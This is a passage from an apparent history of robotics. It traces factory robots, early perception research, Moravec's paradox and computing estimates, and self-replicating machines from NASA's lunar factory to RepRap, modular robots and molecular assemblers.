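At a party in 1956, Devol met Joseph Engelberger, an executive at a controls company and a fan of Isaac Asimov's robot stories. "Sounds like a robot to me," Engelberger said, according to Smithsonian magazine's *How Robots Left the Lab and Started Helping Humans*. The two founded Unimation to make the machine, which they called the Unimate. Available components were unsuitable, so the company designed and machined nearly every part itself, according to History of Information's *George Devol Invents Unimate, the First Industrial Robot*.

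The first Unimate robot installed on an assembly line, in 1961, unloaded a die-casting press, which forces molten metal into a mould, at a General Motors plant in Trenton, New Jersey (The Henry Ford, *Robot, First Unimate Robot Ever Installed on an Assembly Line, 1961*). The 4,000-pound robot picked up red-hot door handles, gearshift knobs and similar parts and dropped them into cooling liquid. Workers further down the line then trimmed and polished the parts by hand. Assembly Magazine puts the robot's price at $25,000 and the programming time at about an hour.

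Moving castings from a press to a tank of liquid suited a machine that could only repeat the same motions. The press left every casting in the same place, and putting it in the tank took little precision. The work was also hot and dangerous, which was a good reason to take people off it.

Brooks (2021) explains in *The Origin of Robot Arm Programming Languages* that the first Unimate had no programming language because it had no computer, which would have been too expensive. It stored a list of positions and made no decisions. According to the National Inventors Hall of Fame's *The Invention of the Industrial Robot*, a Unimate conducted the band on *The Tonight Show* in 1966, knocked a golf ball into a cup and opened a can of beer. An arm can do all three by replaying recorded positions, provided that someone puts the ball, the cup and the can exactly where they were during rehearsal.

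Sales grew slowly. US Industries sold a rival programmable arm, the TransfeRobot, to makers of clocks, typewriters, cars and candy, but Cyberneticzoo's history of the *TransfeRobot* reports that the company left the business in 1963 for financial reasons. Unimation began full production in 1966 and made its first profit in 1975. *The Impacts of Industrial Robots* (Ayres and Miller, 1981) gives estimates of 200 robots in the United States in 1970 and 4,000 in 1980. Smithsonian magazine repeats a trade association's statement that General Motors had 450 die-casting robots "in short order", but reaching that number must have taken at least a decade if the 1970 estimate is even roughly right. By mid-1981 American manufacturers had about one robot for every 2,900 production workers, and six firms, three of them in the car industry, owned almost 30% of the robots.

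### Why a new program was not enough

A Unimate could measure the positions of its own joints but not the position of an object such as a door handle. Gevarter (1982) explains in *An Overview of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, a survey for NASA, that if a robot has only internal sensors, someone has to place each workpiece very carefully, often with an expensive fixture (a holder that keeps a part in an exact position) or a feeding device. Ayres and Miller found that robots were useful only where engineers could remove practically all the variability from the workplace. Picking standard parts out of a bin, which is trivially easy for a person, was extremely difficult for a robot. Robots did best at passing parts from one machine to another, because the first machine had already put each part in a known position and orientation.

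Suppose a factory wanted to move its robot from door handles to brackets. Recording the new motions might take an hour. But the old gripper might not hold a bracket, and in 1982 most grippers were still specific to one application and usually supplied by the customer. Someone would also have to design and build new fixtures and connect the robot to the new machinery, so that it did not reach into a press before the press opened. Engineers might have to move a two-ton arm across the factory, then test everything together. Ayres and Miller's interviews with industrial users suggested that a robot usually stayed on one application, partly because it was hard to move.

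*Machine vision streamlines robotic handling of engine parts* describes the same problem on a later production line. The original robot cell had 12 fixtures, and the robot picked parts from fixed, programmed points. About a year later, engineers replaced the fixtures with conveyors carrying parts on specially shaped pallets. The cell was still inflexible because each new part required new pallet fixtures and reprogramming, and the engineers eventually added a camera.

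Gevarter gives the usual formula for deciding whether a robot was worth buying, *P* = *I* / (*L* − *E*), where *P* is the payback period in years, *I* the total investment including fixtures, *L* the annual saving in labour and *E* the annual upkeep. Companies typically wanted *P* to be three years or less. In an invented example, a robot costs $50,000, plus another $50,000 for tooling and installation, and it saves $45,000 a year in wages but costs $5,000 a year to maintain. It pays for itself in 100,000 / 40,000 = 2.5 years. If the product changes before then and the new tooling and installation cost another $50,000, payback takes 3.75 years, even if the new program is free. A perfectly reprogrammable robot could therefore be a bad purchase for a factory that often changed its products.

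Computers of the 1950s were much easier to switch between tasks. In 1953 the computer at the Institute for Advanced Study did defence calculations by day. At night, Nils Barricelli, a visiting scientist, used it to simulate evolution with numbers that copied themselves and mutated, and nobody had to rebuild the computer for him. He later ran further experiments on an IBM 704 in New York.

Punched cards were something like fixtures for computers, because someone had to punch their holes in exact positions. But the same type of card could carry a payroll or a table of missile trajectories, while a holder shaped for a door handle is no use for a gearbox. Devol missed this difference in his comparison with office machines. Office work, unlike factory work, had already reduced its materials to letters and digits.

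Fixtures remain expensive. Assembly Magazine's *Flexible Fixtures for Automated Assembly* estimates that dedicated fixtures can make up 10 to 20% of an assembly system's cost, and says they are practical only for large volumes of a few products. According to The Robot Report, an integrator (a company that installs robots in factories) told MIT researchers that "robots are now inexpensive, but integration is not".

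Reprogramming was still valuable within these limits. Massey-Ferguson, the tractor maker, had planned a custom-built line for making gears in Detroit, but found robots cheaper and quicker to install. Ayres and Miller place robots between specialised machines, which were usually faster for mass production, and skilled machinists, who could usually make a single item before anyone had finished programming a robot to do it. Robots made most sense for the batches in between, which accounted for a large share of manufacturing. So Devol was right about cams, but an arm able to make any motion still could not do every job.

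Experience in these factories also casts doubt on Moore's ranking. Moore expected ordinary engineering to handle assembly once the chemistry was solved, but 25 years later, with minor exceptions, robots still could not do existing assembly-line jobs efficiently. They could not pick the right part from a mixed pile, and they lacked a gripper that could handle many shapes. Moore's plant would have had one advantage, because a machine that makes its own parts can keep track of where it puts them. Ayres and Miller thought new factories could similarly avoid some of the difficulty by keeping every part in a known orientation from the moment it arrived.

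### Computers and the case for sensors

Very few robots in factories had computer control as late as 1981, although computers should have removed most of the trouble if it lay mainly in programming. At Stanford in the early 1970s, Richard Paul wrote WAVE, which Brooks considers the first language for controlling an arm in a task as sophisticated as assembly. One WAVE program had the arm pick up a pin and try to put it into a hole, moving it around and trying again until it went in. Unlike a replayed recording, the program's next step could depend on the forces on the arm. Cincinnati Milacron sold the first robot controlled by a minicomputer in 1974, and in 1978 Unimation acquired the PUMA, the first commercial robot with a programming language.

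A program can respond to a misplaced part only if a sensor detects it, and factories had installed few sensors. In a 1980 survey that Gevarter reproduces, Japanese companies mainly wanted robots that moved more flexibly, worked faster and were easier to program, perhaps because they had arranged their production lines around robots that could not see. But American robot users at a National Bureau of Standards workshop wanted simple vision for welding and a sense of touch for assembly. In 1979 another workshop recommended spending 26% of American robotics research money on vision and 11% on touch and force sensing, compared with 12% on programming robots away from the production line.

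## Perception, computing power and Moravec's paradox, 1966 to 2008

The robots that factories bought in the 1970s could not see, but a few laboratories had been working on robots with cameras since the 1960s. Unlike a Unimate, these robots could respond to a misplaced object. But they took hours to do simple jobs, and some needed rooms as carefully prepared as a production line.

### Shakey's painted rooms

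From 1966 to 1972 the Stanford Research Institute in California built and ran Shakey, a rack of electronics on wheels with a television camera, a range-finder and touch-sensitive whiskers. A large computer controlled it by radio. The original plan, reprinted by Nilsson (1984) in *Shakey the Robot*, treated arms and grasping as irrelevant to the project. It also ruled out extensive research on vision, because the team expected existing methods to be good enough. But Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues (2017) recall in *Shakey* that very little usable vision software existed, so the team had to write its own.

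The team also simplified what the camera saw. Shakey worked in half a dozen rooms containing only large blocks and wedges, painted plain red, grey or white so that their edges showed. The floor tiles had no visible markings, and evenly spaced ceiling lights removed most shadows. A dark strip along the bottom of each wall helped the program correct errors in the robot's estimated position.

Shakey's program modeled these rooms as a list of statements, such as which box was in which room. A planner called STRIPS searched for a sequence of actions that would achieve a goal, using a list of what had to be true before each action and what the action would change. To go through a door, for example, the robot had to be next to it and the door had to be clear, and afterwards the robot would be in the other room. Nilsson describes a test in which Shakey has to block a doorway with a box, and the researchers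 put another box in its way. The camera detects the new box, the program adds it to the model, and Shakey takes a different route and finishes the job.

On a very good day, Shakey could carry out a plan like this over several hours, according to Moravec's *Shakey the robot* (1998). Kuipers and colleagues estimate that it probably travelled less than a kilometre in total. The MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks notes in *Intelligence Without Reason* (1991) that Shakey and similar robots spent much of their computing time on perception and building the model, and relatively little on planning and acting. Shakey's builders judged their first step towards general vision to be "very small indeed".

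### Twenty metres in five hours

The Stanford Cart began in the early 1960s as a NASA-funded study of how to drive a lunar rover from Earth. In the 1970s Hans Moravec, then a graduate student, wrote a program to steer it through cluttered spaces using only a television camera. At each stop, the camera slid along a half-metre track and took nine pictures. The program picked about 30 distinctive patches, such as corners, in the middle picture and looked for them in the other eight. Nearby objects shift more between pictures than distant ones, so the size of the shift gave the distance. Each of the 36 possible pairs of pictures gave a separate estimate of the distance, so a few bad matches did little harm. The Cart then moved about a metre and repeated the process.

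The Stanford Cart took 10 to 15 minutes to travel each metre and about five hours to finish a 20-metre course, according to *The Stanford Cart and The CMU Rover* (Moravec, 1983). *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World by a Seeing Robot* (Moravec, 1980) reported that the program never missed a chair. But it failed to detect white cardboard trees and rocks about half the time, because their plain surfaces gave it nothing to match, and the Cart ran into one of them. Outdoors, the program used the edges of shadows as landmarks, although the shadows moved by up to half a metre between stops.

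Moravec found it ironic that Shakey could deal only with plain solid shapes. Shakey's program relied on clean edges and the Cart's relied on texture, but a robot in an ordinary kitchen would have to handle both plain objects, such as white plates, and patterned ones, such as curtains.

### The paradox

By 1965, programs that worked only with symbols could solve calculus problems and play good checkers. But when laboratories connected computers to cameras and arms in the early 1970s, the best programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed completely, as Moravec (1991) recalled in *The Universal Robot*.

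The best-known statement of this contrast comes from Moravec's book *Mind Children* (1988), which the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan quotes in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026). Moravec wrote that it is comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility.

Moravec explained the paradox through evolution. For hundreds of millions of years, animals had to see and move well to survive, so large parts of the brain became very efficient at it. Everyone has these skills, so people don't notice how difficult they are. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people are not very good at it. William Shanks spent several years calculating 707 digits of pi by hand, but a mistake made every digit after the 527th wrong. In 1989 a computer calculated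 more than a billion digits. Moravec concluded that abstract thought is "not all that intrinsically difficult; it just seems so when we do it".

Marvin Minsky, who founded MIT's AI laboratory, made a similar comparison with small children in a 2011 Web of Stories interview, *Why can't machines do things that babies can?* He said that no program he knew of really understood why a string can pull an object but not push it, and that no robot had the general physical competence of a two- or three-year-old. He partly blamed researchers for insisting on physical robots. A laboratory robot might work for only three hours a day, and a student might need six weeks to run an experiment on it that would take five minutes with a simulated stick figure. But the simulation would be useful only if somebody had already programmed it to model string realistically.

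### From the retina to the brain

If perception is hard because the brain devotes so much machinery to it, a robot may need a comparable amount of computing power. Moravec tried to work out how much. The version in Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots* (2008) has three steps:

1. Circuits in the retina, at the back of the eye, look for edges and motion in about a million small regions of the image, about ten times a second. That makes 10 million detections a second.
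2. A robot vision program needs at least 100 computer instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes at least a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second).
3. The brain weighs 1,500 grams, which is 75,000 times as much as the retina's 0.02 grams of processing circuitry. Multiplying 1,000 MIPS by 75,000 gives 75 million MIPS, which Moravec rounded up to 100 million, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

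Moravec (1998) reports in *Power and Presence* that the computers available to AI researchers stayed at about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990. Computing became much cheaper, but the budget for each research machine fell just as fast. If Moravec's estimate was right, researchers had about a hundred-millionth of the power they needed for a human-like robot. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought that existing computers were fast enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls McCarthy joking that the breakthroughs would take "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins".

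The weakest step is scaling up from the retina to the brain, because it only works if a gram of brain does about as much computing as a gram of retina. Moravec had estimated 10¹² operations a second in the 1970s by counting switching operations, and 10¹³ in the 1980s by scaling up from the retina by number of neurons. Scaling by volume instead raised the figure to 10¹⁴.

Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 with about a thirtieth of the estimated power. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured that fraction, and a tenth or a hundredth might have seemed just as plausible.

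### Universal robots by 2010

Moravec combined this estimate with the falling price of computing to forecast four generations of "universal robots". He gave the dates below in 1991 and the computing power figures in 2008.

| Period | Comparable animal | Power (MIPS) | What the robot could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2010 | Lizard | 20,000 | Follow a separate program for each simple chore |
| 2010–2020 | Mouse | 100,000 | Learn from rewards and penalties |
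| 2020–2030 | Monkey | 5 million | Practise in a simulation before acting |
| 2030–2040 | Human | 100 million | Reason at least as well as people |

Moravec's example was a robot making beef Stroganoff. A robot of the 2000s might bang its elbow every time it chopped the meat, until the manufacturer fixed its program. One from the 2010s would gradually learn to use its other hand, and one from the 2020s would discover the problem in simulation before it started cooking. In 1991 Moravec thought the lizard stage needed about 1,000 MIPS. By 2008 he had raised his estimate to about 20,000, but he still expected robots at that stage by 2010.

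By 2004, several supercomputers had passed Moravec's 1980s estimate of the brain's computing power, and by 2008 home computers had reached 10,000 MIPS. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip launched in 2022, can do nearly 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second, almost ten times his final estimate, although each operation does less than one of the instructions he was counting.

In 2008 Moravec still expected robots that could vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the rubbish by 2010. By then people could buy robot vacuum cleaners, but not a universal robot that could do almost any simple chore. In 2026, Figure AI's robot still failed at almost half of its tasks in unfamiliar homes.

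Faster computers helped. In 1995 an experimental vehicle called Navlab V crossed the United States, driving itself more than 95% of the time with a 25-MIPS laptop. Ten years later several driverless cars completed a 132-mile desert course. But Moravec had also said it would count against his theory if robots still lacked some skills after computers had enough power to match a whole brain. Housework now seems to be such a skill. Computing power was clearly not enough, but this doesn't prove that brains can do something computers can't, since researchers may simply lack the right program or training data.

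Moravec reported a different complaint from industrial customers, who rejected mobile robots that worked perfectly for a month and then got stuck in a corner or fell down the stairs. They wanted at least six months without trouble. Moravec also assumed that existing mechanical arms were good enough for manual work. Brooks disputed this in 2025 because robot hands lack a good sense of touch.

### Brooks's alternative

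In the mid-1980s Brooks came to believe that robots like Shakey and the Cart had the wrong design. They sensed the world, built a model of it, planned within the model and then acted. Brooks argued that a complete model was impossible to build, and unnecessary because a robot could keep checking its sensors instead. His slogan was "The world is its own best model." He also pointed out that neurons send at most about a thousand signals a second. When a person reacts within a fraction of a second, the signal can pass through only a limited number of steps, which leaves little time for elaborate planning.

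Brooks's robots ran several simple behaviours at once, without a central model. In his robot Allen, lower layers of control reacted directly to the surroundings. How We Get To Next's *Animals vs Robots* explains that an upper layer tracked how far the robot had actually moved and sent corrections. Allen behaved rather like an insect, running away from people and looking for a quiet place to hide. It needed only cheap processors, and Brooks reported that it did better than the Cart on comparable tasks with much less computing, even allowing for its different sensors.

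Brooks thought this approach could eventually account for all of intelligence. It worked well for vacuuming. iRobot, which Brooks co-founded, launched the Roomba in 2002, and the early versions covered a floor by moving more or less at random. But in 2015 iRobot introduced a Roomba that built a map. For most chores, a robot needs some kind of model of its surroundings. A robot fetching a cup from a closed cupboard can't sense the cup until it opens the door, so it has to remember or guess where the cup is.

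Oren Etzioni, another AI researcher, replied in *Intelligence without Robots* that AI research did not need robots, because operating systems and databases were also real environments and much cheaper to experiment in. The later success of AI agents that work entirely in software supports his argument, but it has not led to a robot that can do housework.

### Does the paradox explain anything?

Narayanan argues that nobody has ever tested Moravec's paradox. Researchers pay attention to tasks that are easy for people but hard for machines, such as football, and to the reverse, such as searching the web. They are less interested in tasks that are easy for both, such as noughts and crosses, or hard for both, such as predicting share prices. If they leave out those tasks, difficulty for people and difficulty for machines will look like opposites.

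This is a good objection to the paradox as a general law, but it is weaker against Moravec's own comparisons. Choosing a chess move and moving the piece are parts of the same game, so he did not have to look for an unusual example. In 1991 two desk-sized computers at Carnegie Mellon could play at grandmaster level, but roboticists could build only a complex and unreliable machine for finding and moving ordinary chess pieces. Such cases at least show that people's sense of what is easy is a poor guide to what is easy to automate.

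If the evolutionary explanation means that older skills are always harder to automate, it predicts poorly. Eyes are hundreds of millions of years older than human hands, yet computers became much better at recognising objects around 2012, while robots still struggle to handle household objects. Narayanan notes that researchers had most of the ideas behind this breakthrough in the 1980s but needed graphics processors to make them work. Moravec was therefore right that vision needed much more computing power, but the breakthrough came from neural networks, which he had listed in 1991 among the fads of the 1980s.

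AI's recent success in mathematics seems to support the paradox. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* mentions gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and AI has since solved famous open problems, while robots still have trouble tidying a kitchen. But unlike the small reasoning programs Moravec had in mind, these AI systems learned from enormous amounts of text, using data centres full of chips. Moravec also expected machines to reason about everyday life only after robots had learned to perceive and simulate their surroundings, yet language models can already explain why a string can't push an object, without ever having handled string.

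Narayanan suggests that the availability of feedback may matter more than biology. A chess program can play millions of games, each with an immediate result, and a computer can check a formal proof automatically. But to test whether a robot can load a dishwasher, somebody has to let it try, inspect the result and put the dirty plates back for the next attempt. This difference in feedback explains the gap between mathematics and housework better than how long ago the skills evolved, and engineers can reduce it by cutting the time and labor each attempt takes.

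## Self-replicating factories and printers, 1980 to 2025

While roboticists were trying to make machines see, a few engineers returned to the question of where a self-copying machine would get its parts, which von Neumann had set aside. In the summer of 1980, NASA gathered a group at the University of Santa Clara in California for about ten weeks to study automation in space. One team sketched a factory that would land on the Moon, make its own parts from lunar soil and build copies of itself. The design resembled Moore's artificial plants, but this team estimated the mass of every major subsystem.

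The design appears in NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), along with four properties that the team took from von Neumann: universal computation, universal construction, self-reproduction, and the ability to handle the same kinds of matter, energy and information that make up the machine. The team warned that self-reproduction means little if the parts are too complete. A robot could then "reproduce" just by pushing a fuse into a second, otherwise finished robot.

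### A 100-ton seed

The factory would start as a 100-ton "seed", roughly what four Apollo missions could carry to the Moon, and unfold into a disc 120 metres across. Mining robots (modified front loaders) would dig up soil and take it to chemical plants, which would separate it into useful elements. Other machines would cast parts from basalt, iron, aluminium or magnesium and trim them with lasers. Assembly robots would then fit the parts together. Five paving robots would make the floor by melting soil into slabs with focused sunlight.

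| Subsystem | Estimated mass (kg) |
|---|---|
| Chemical processing | 15,300–76,400 |
| Solar canopy | 22,000 |
| Parts fabrication | 137–20,400 |
| Paving robots | 12,000 |
| Mining robots | 4,400 |
| Mobile assembly and repair robots | 4,000 |
| Warehouse, transport vehicles and navigation beacons | 3,000 |
| Central computer | 2,200 |
| Fixed assembly robots | 83–1,150 |
| **Total** | **63,100–145,600** |

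Estimates of the size of the parts fabrication equipment were very uncertain. The highest was about 150 times the lowest, and the team called its numbers crude.

The planned replication time of one working year was a trial value, which the team picked before estimating how heavy the subsystems would have to be to achieve it. In the growth table, each working year takes two calendar years, and the first working year is spent on setup. If each factory then builds one copy per working year, there are 512 factories after ten working years, producing 51,200 tons a year. If all the factories work together on each new one, the second copy takes half as long as the first, the third takes a third as long, and so on, giving 12,367 factories after ten working years. After 18 working years, they produce about 3.7 billion tons a year, close to the team's estimate for all human industry.

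### Closure

Those figures assume complete closure, with nothing supplied from Earth. The team divided closure into three kinds. A factory has matter closure if it can obtain and shape every material and part it is made of. It has energy closure if it can generate enough power, in the right form, to build itself. It has information closure if it can direct all the work without outside help.

If people on Earth steered the lunar robots, for example, the factory could still copy itself physically, but it would lack information closure. In a separate account of the design, Freitas and Zachary (1981) mention a planned factory near Lake Yamanaka in Japan where Fujitsu Fanuc's robots would make other robots. The company expected to need only 100 supervisory staff. Even if everything else had been automatic, the factory would have depended on those 100 people for information closure.

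To find what a factory cannot make, the NASA team proposed listing everything in it and asking eleven questions. The questions cover whether the factory can assemble all of its machines and subassemblies, make all of their parts, extract the materials and mine the minerals. They also cover whether it can transport, inspect, store, repair, control and power everything. Whenever the answer is no, the engineers add a machine that fills the gap. The new machine has parts of its own, so they have to ask the questions again.

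Suppose the factory can't make ball bearings. The engineers add a grinding machine, which needs an abrasive wheel, so they add a kiln to make wheels, and the kiln needs a heat-resistant lining. Once the factory can make every kind of part, they check whether it can make enough of each, and then whether it can make them fast enough. Finally, they remove any capacity the factory doesn't need.

This process may never finish. If making each part requires, on average, one or more new kinds of part, the list grows forever. If the average is below one, the list stops growing. A factory that starts with 1,000 kinds of part and needs an average of 0.5 new kinds for each will need 1,000 + 500 + 250 + …, or 2,000 kinds in total. With an average of 0.9, it will need 10,000. The team was confident that a complete list exists because human industry as a whole already makes all its own machines, with people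 doing much of the work. But according to NASA's report, nobody knew how small a self-sufficient set of machines could be.

The team did quantify one part of the problem, the supply of chemical elements. The extraction ratio is the mass of soil that the factory must process for each kilogram of machinery. For a single element, it is *O* / (*E* × *I*), where *O* is the element's share of the finished machine, *E* is the fraction that the chemical plant recovers and *I* is the element's share of the soil. Copper makes up only 14.4 parts per million of the soil in the Moon's dark plains, so a machine that is 1% copper requires about 750 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machine if the plant recovers 93% of the copper. Aluminium makes up 6.8% of the soil and, under the same assumptions, requires only 0.16 kilograms. The design therefore used aluminium wire, insulated with spun basalt.

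Freitas and Zachary calculated that a factory using 18 elements would need 45 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machinery to supply all of them. With the 84 elements used by American industry, it would need 2,984 kilograms. In both cases, however, no more than 14 kilograms of soil would supply 90% of the required mass. They concluded that it might be cheaper to import the last 5 to 10% from Earth.

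### How imports limit growth

A 100-ton factory that made 95% of its own mass would need 5 tons of parts from Earth for each copy, so each imported ton would support 20 tons of new factory. That ratio would be very good for a single lunar base.

But suppose rockets can deliver at most 100 tons of these parts a year, enough for 20 copies. One factory, doubling every year, becomes 32 after five years. Doubling again would take 160 tons of imports, so from then on the factories can add only 20 copies a year. After ten years there are 132 factories, compared with 1,024 with continued doubling. After twenty there are 332, compared with about a million.

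If the closure by mass is *c* and yearly imports are *S* tons, the factories can add at most *S* / (1 − *c*) tons a year. With 100 tons of imports, the limit is 1,000 tons at 90% closure, 2,000 at 95% and 10,000 at 99%. Once the factories reach the limit, growth is linear. To keep doubling, they need either full closure or a supplier whose deliveries also double every year.

Engineers nicknamed the imported parts "vitamins". The examples in NASA's report are microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, which weigh little but are hard to make. Making a chip that weighs a gram takes very pure chemicals, accurate optics and a long series of specialised machines, each with hard-to-make parts of its own. The lunar design set aside about three tons for making electronics, but a single machine that prints today's most advanced chips weighs more than the whole 100-ton seed.

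Bearings and instruments are also difficult because a factory can't tell whether a bearing is round to a thousandth of a millimetre without an instrument at least that accurate, which it must also be able to make. The calculations of 90% closure or more cover the supply of elements and some kinds of space manufacturing that did not involve replication. They don't show whether a factory supplied with iron and chromium could make its own ball bearings, or the instruments to measure them.

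In *Entropy, Symmetry, and the Difficulty of Self-Replication* (2022), the roboticist Gregory Chirikjian recommends accepting the limit on what a self-replicating factory can make for itself. A lunar factory could make heavy structural parts and import its computers, lasers and some chemicals. Chirikjian also sees this dependence on imports as a safety measure, since people could stop the machines from multiplying by cutting off the supply.

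### RepRap

Adrian Bowyer, an engineer at the University of Bath, accepted a similar compromise. He noted that almost every living thing depends on other species, so he saw little reason for a machine on Earth to be self-sufficient. His RepRap project, which began in 2004, designed a 3D printer that would make many of its own parts and leave the assembly to people. Jones, Haufe and colleagues (2011) explain in *RepRap* that machines are accurate and tireless but "fumble at manipulative tasks that would not tax a small child". In return for assembling the printer, its owners could print other useful things. The paper compares them to bees, which pollinate clover in exchange for nectar.

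Because the printer was meant to copy itself, the team rejected printing methods that needed a laser or an inkjet head, which a RepRap was unlikely to be able to make. It chose a method that melts a plastic filament and lays it down in thin layers. This takes very little force, so the printer did not need the massive cast base of a machine tool.

A commercial machine printed the plastic parts for the first production RepRap, which the team built in 2007. That printer then made a set of parts for a second. On 29 May 2008, the second printer made its first part, a belt tensioner for itself, in about 20 minutes. After people adjusted it using digital callipers, which neither printer could make, the second printer worked as well as the first.

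The printer made 48% of its own parts by count, excluding nuts, bolts and washers, or only 13% including them. The parts it couldn't make ranged from very simple items, such as steel rods, to motors and electronics that were far too complex for it. A second version kept the share at 48% while cutting the cost of materials from €500 to €350. Its plastic parts totalled 1,110 millilitres, which would take nearly 60 hours to print at the stated speed. Replacing its ball bearings with plain ones raised the share to 57%. According to the RepRap website, the share is 70%, and later versions should be able to make circuitry, but not chips.

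Jones and colleagues estimated that there were about 4,500 RepRaps and related printers by 2010, up from four at the start of 2008. The total includes printers that companies made with laser cutters, and the team did not know how many had been made using another RepRap. Hackaday's *Getting It Right by Getting It Wrong* (2016) argued that hardly any owners printed other printers, because a mass-produced one cost much less. A machine that can copy much of itself may therefore not be worth using that way, since a factory with moulds and bulk orders can make the same plastic bracket faster and more cheaply.

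### Robots built from robot modules

Other researchers worked on assembly, which RepRap left to people. In 2002 Matt Moses, at the University of New Mexico, built a machine from 16 types of snap-together part. It was meant to assemble a copy of itself, but Jones and colleagues report that its structure was not stiff enough and it needed help to finish. In 2003 Chirikjian's group demonstrated a robot that assembled a copy of itself in 135 seconds, using three assembly stations. It worked with prebuilt subsystems, so most of the construction was already done. *Comprehensive Survey of Evolutionary Morphological Soft Robotic Systems* (2017) describes related prototypes that used LEGO Mindstorms kits.

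The best-known demonstration came from Hod Lipson's laboratory at Cornell University. *Self-reproducing machines* (Zykov, Mytilinaios and Adams, 2005) describes a robot made of identical cubes. Each cube is split diagonally into two halves that can swivel, so a stack of them can bend like an arm, and electromagnets let the cubes grip and release each other. The stack picks up new cubes and piles them into a second stack. This took about two and a half minutes, with people refilling two "feeding" points, according to the paper's figure caption as copied by the blogger pmokeefe (2005) in *Robotics*. Weiss reported in *Science News* that every cube also contained a microprocessor and a motor, and The Engineer reported that the cubes drew their power from the table.

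Lipson later moved to Columbia University, where his group studied robots that grow by adding parts, a process it calls "robot metabolism". *Robot Metabolism* (Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) describes bars that stretch from 28 to 43 centimetres and have magnets at both ends. Six bars joined into a flat shape that folded itself into a tetrahedron, a pyramid with a triangular base. The tetrahedron then picked up a seventh bar as a walking stick and went downhill about two-thirds faster. Another tetrahedron dropped a bar whose battery had run out and replaced it.

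A person controlled the bars from a keyboard throughout. Forming the tetrahedron took 37 attempts, during which the researchers kept adjusting the slope, the carpet and an obstacle for it to lean on. In another experiment, a finished robot lifted flat bars to help them form a new tetrahedron, which worked in three of the last ten attempts. Each bar contained two motors, a microcontroller, a Wi-Fi antenna and batteries, and cost more than $200 in materials. Wyder and colleagues suggest that such bars could "grow" even if they moved at random. Their simulations only partly support this, since 2,000 random runs often produced the flat shape but never the tetrahedron.

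*Robotic Budding* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, October 2026), from the same group, described robots of three and five modules that each collected enough spare modules to build a copy of itself. The modules again contained motors, batteries and a microcontroller, and a person steered the robots. Each design succeeded once, and the researchers had not yet tested whether the copies could copy themselves.

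Chirikjian suggests measuring such achievements by dividing the complexity of the whole system by the complexity of its most complicated supplied part. One simple way to measure complexity is to count components. A robot made of five identical modules then scores 5, however sophisticated the modules are. Chirikjian guesses that the artificial replicators built by 2022 might score in the tens or hundreds, and a bacterium in the millions because it starts from small molecules.

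Assembly is also harder when parts arrive in disorder. A cube can sit on a table in 24 orientations. If only one is correct and all are equally likely, the robot has to resolve log₂ 24, or about 4.6 bits, of uncertainty for each cube. It has none to resolve if all 24 are equivalent. Symmetrical parts and neat feeding points therefore make assembly much easier, as fixtures did for the Unimate.

None of these robots made a motor or a chip. No compact machine makes such basic parts, but human industry does all the time, so *Evolution of Things* (2011) went too far when it called their replication unsolved "even in principle". Freitas and Merkle's 2004 survey of the field describes 137 design properties of physical replicators, and assembling finished modules addresses only a few.

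### Molecular assemblers

The American engineer Eric Drexler hoped to avoid complicated parts by starting from molecules. His book *Engines of Creation* (1986) proposed an "assembler", a microscopic machine that would hold reactive molecules in exact positions so that they bonded as planned. It would be able to build almost any stable structure, including more assemblers. Atoms of the same kind are identical, so the supplied parts would be as simple as possible and perfectly uniform.

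The chemist Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate, gave the main objection to Drexler's assemblers in 2001. A reaction involves many neighbouring atoms at once, he argued, and the "fingers" needed to control them all would be too fat to fit. The fingers would also be sticky, because the atoms would bond to them and could not be released. Drexler replied that an assembler would not need a finger for every atom, and that enzymes and ribosomes already guide reactions without any. Smalley answered that enzymes and ribosomes work in water and make only a limited range of materials. Molecular machines can build things, as ribosomes do, but nobody has built an assembler with a range close to what Drexler described.

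### Would digital materials help?

Gershenfeld borrowed from the ribosome, but his proposal did not involve working at the scale of atoms. A ribosome joins 20 kinds of amino acid, which have simple properties such as attracting or repelling water. Gershenfeld wanted about 20 kinds of block, with properties such as conducting or insulating, that a machine could combine into motors, sensors and eventually copies of itself. He hoped the blocks might replace the US Defense Department's whole supply chain.

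Like Lego bricks, the blocks would correct small errors of placement, an advantage they would share with digital symbols. If they align themselves from up to 2 millimetres away, an arm accurate to 1 millimetre can put every block in its proper place. The blocks also come apart, so a machine can undo a mistake, which is much harder with a weld.

However, clicking into place does not correct errors in the blocks. If each is 0.01 millimetres too wide, a row of 1,000 will be a centimetre too long. A logic circuit keeps errors from adding up by comparing each signal with a fixed standard, whereas a block lines up only with its neighbours. The wrong kind of block may also fit perfectly, so the assembler has to test each one, as von Neumann's machine on the lake did.

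Strength is also a problem, because a joint that a small robot can easily open may also open under load. Two of the Columbia bars could be pulled apart with about 14 newtons, the weight of 1.4 kilograms. Wyder and colleagues found that a structure's weight grew faster than the strength of its joints, and that three-dimensional structures were more likely to fail if more than four bar ends met at a point. Moses's snap-together machine had a similar weakness.

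Gershenfeld also expected assemblers to be very fast. A ribosome adds only about one amino acid a second, but by his figures a human body has enough ribosomes to place 10¹⁸ parts a second. It has that many because cells make their own ribosomes. Assemblers could multiply in the same way only if something also supplied enough blocks. In 2022 Gershenfeld's group described robots made of standard blocks that carry force, power and data. These robots can assemble similar blocks into structures and more robots, but their motors and electronics still came from ordinary factories. Even if an assembler could build a transistor from conducting and insulating blocks, the transistor would be far larger than one on a chip, so the machine would probably still have to import its processors.

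## Hands, touch and power: the body as the obstacle, 1980 to 2026

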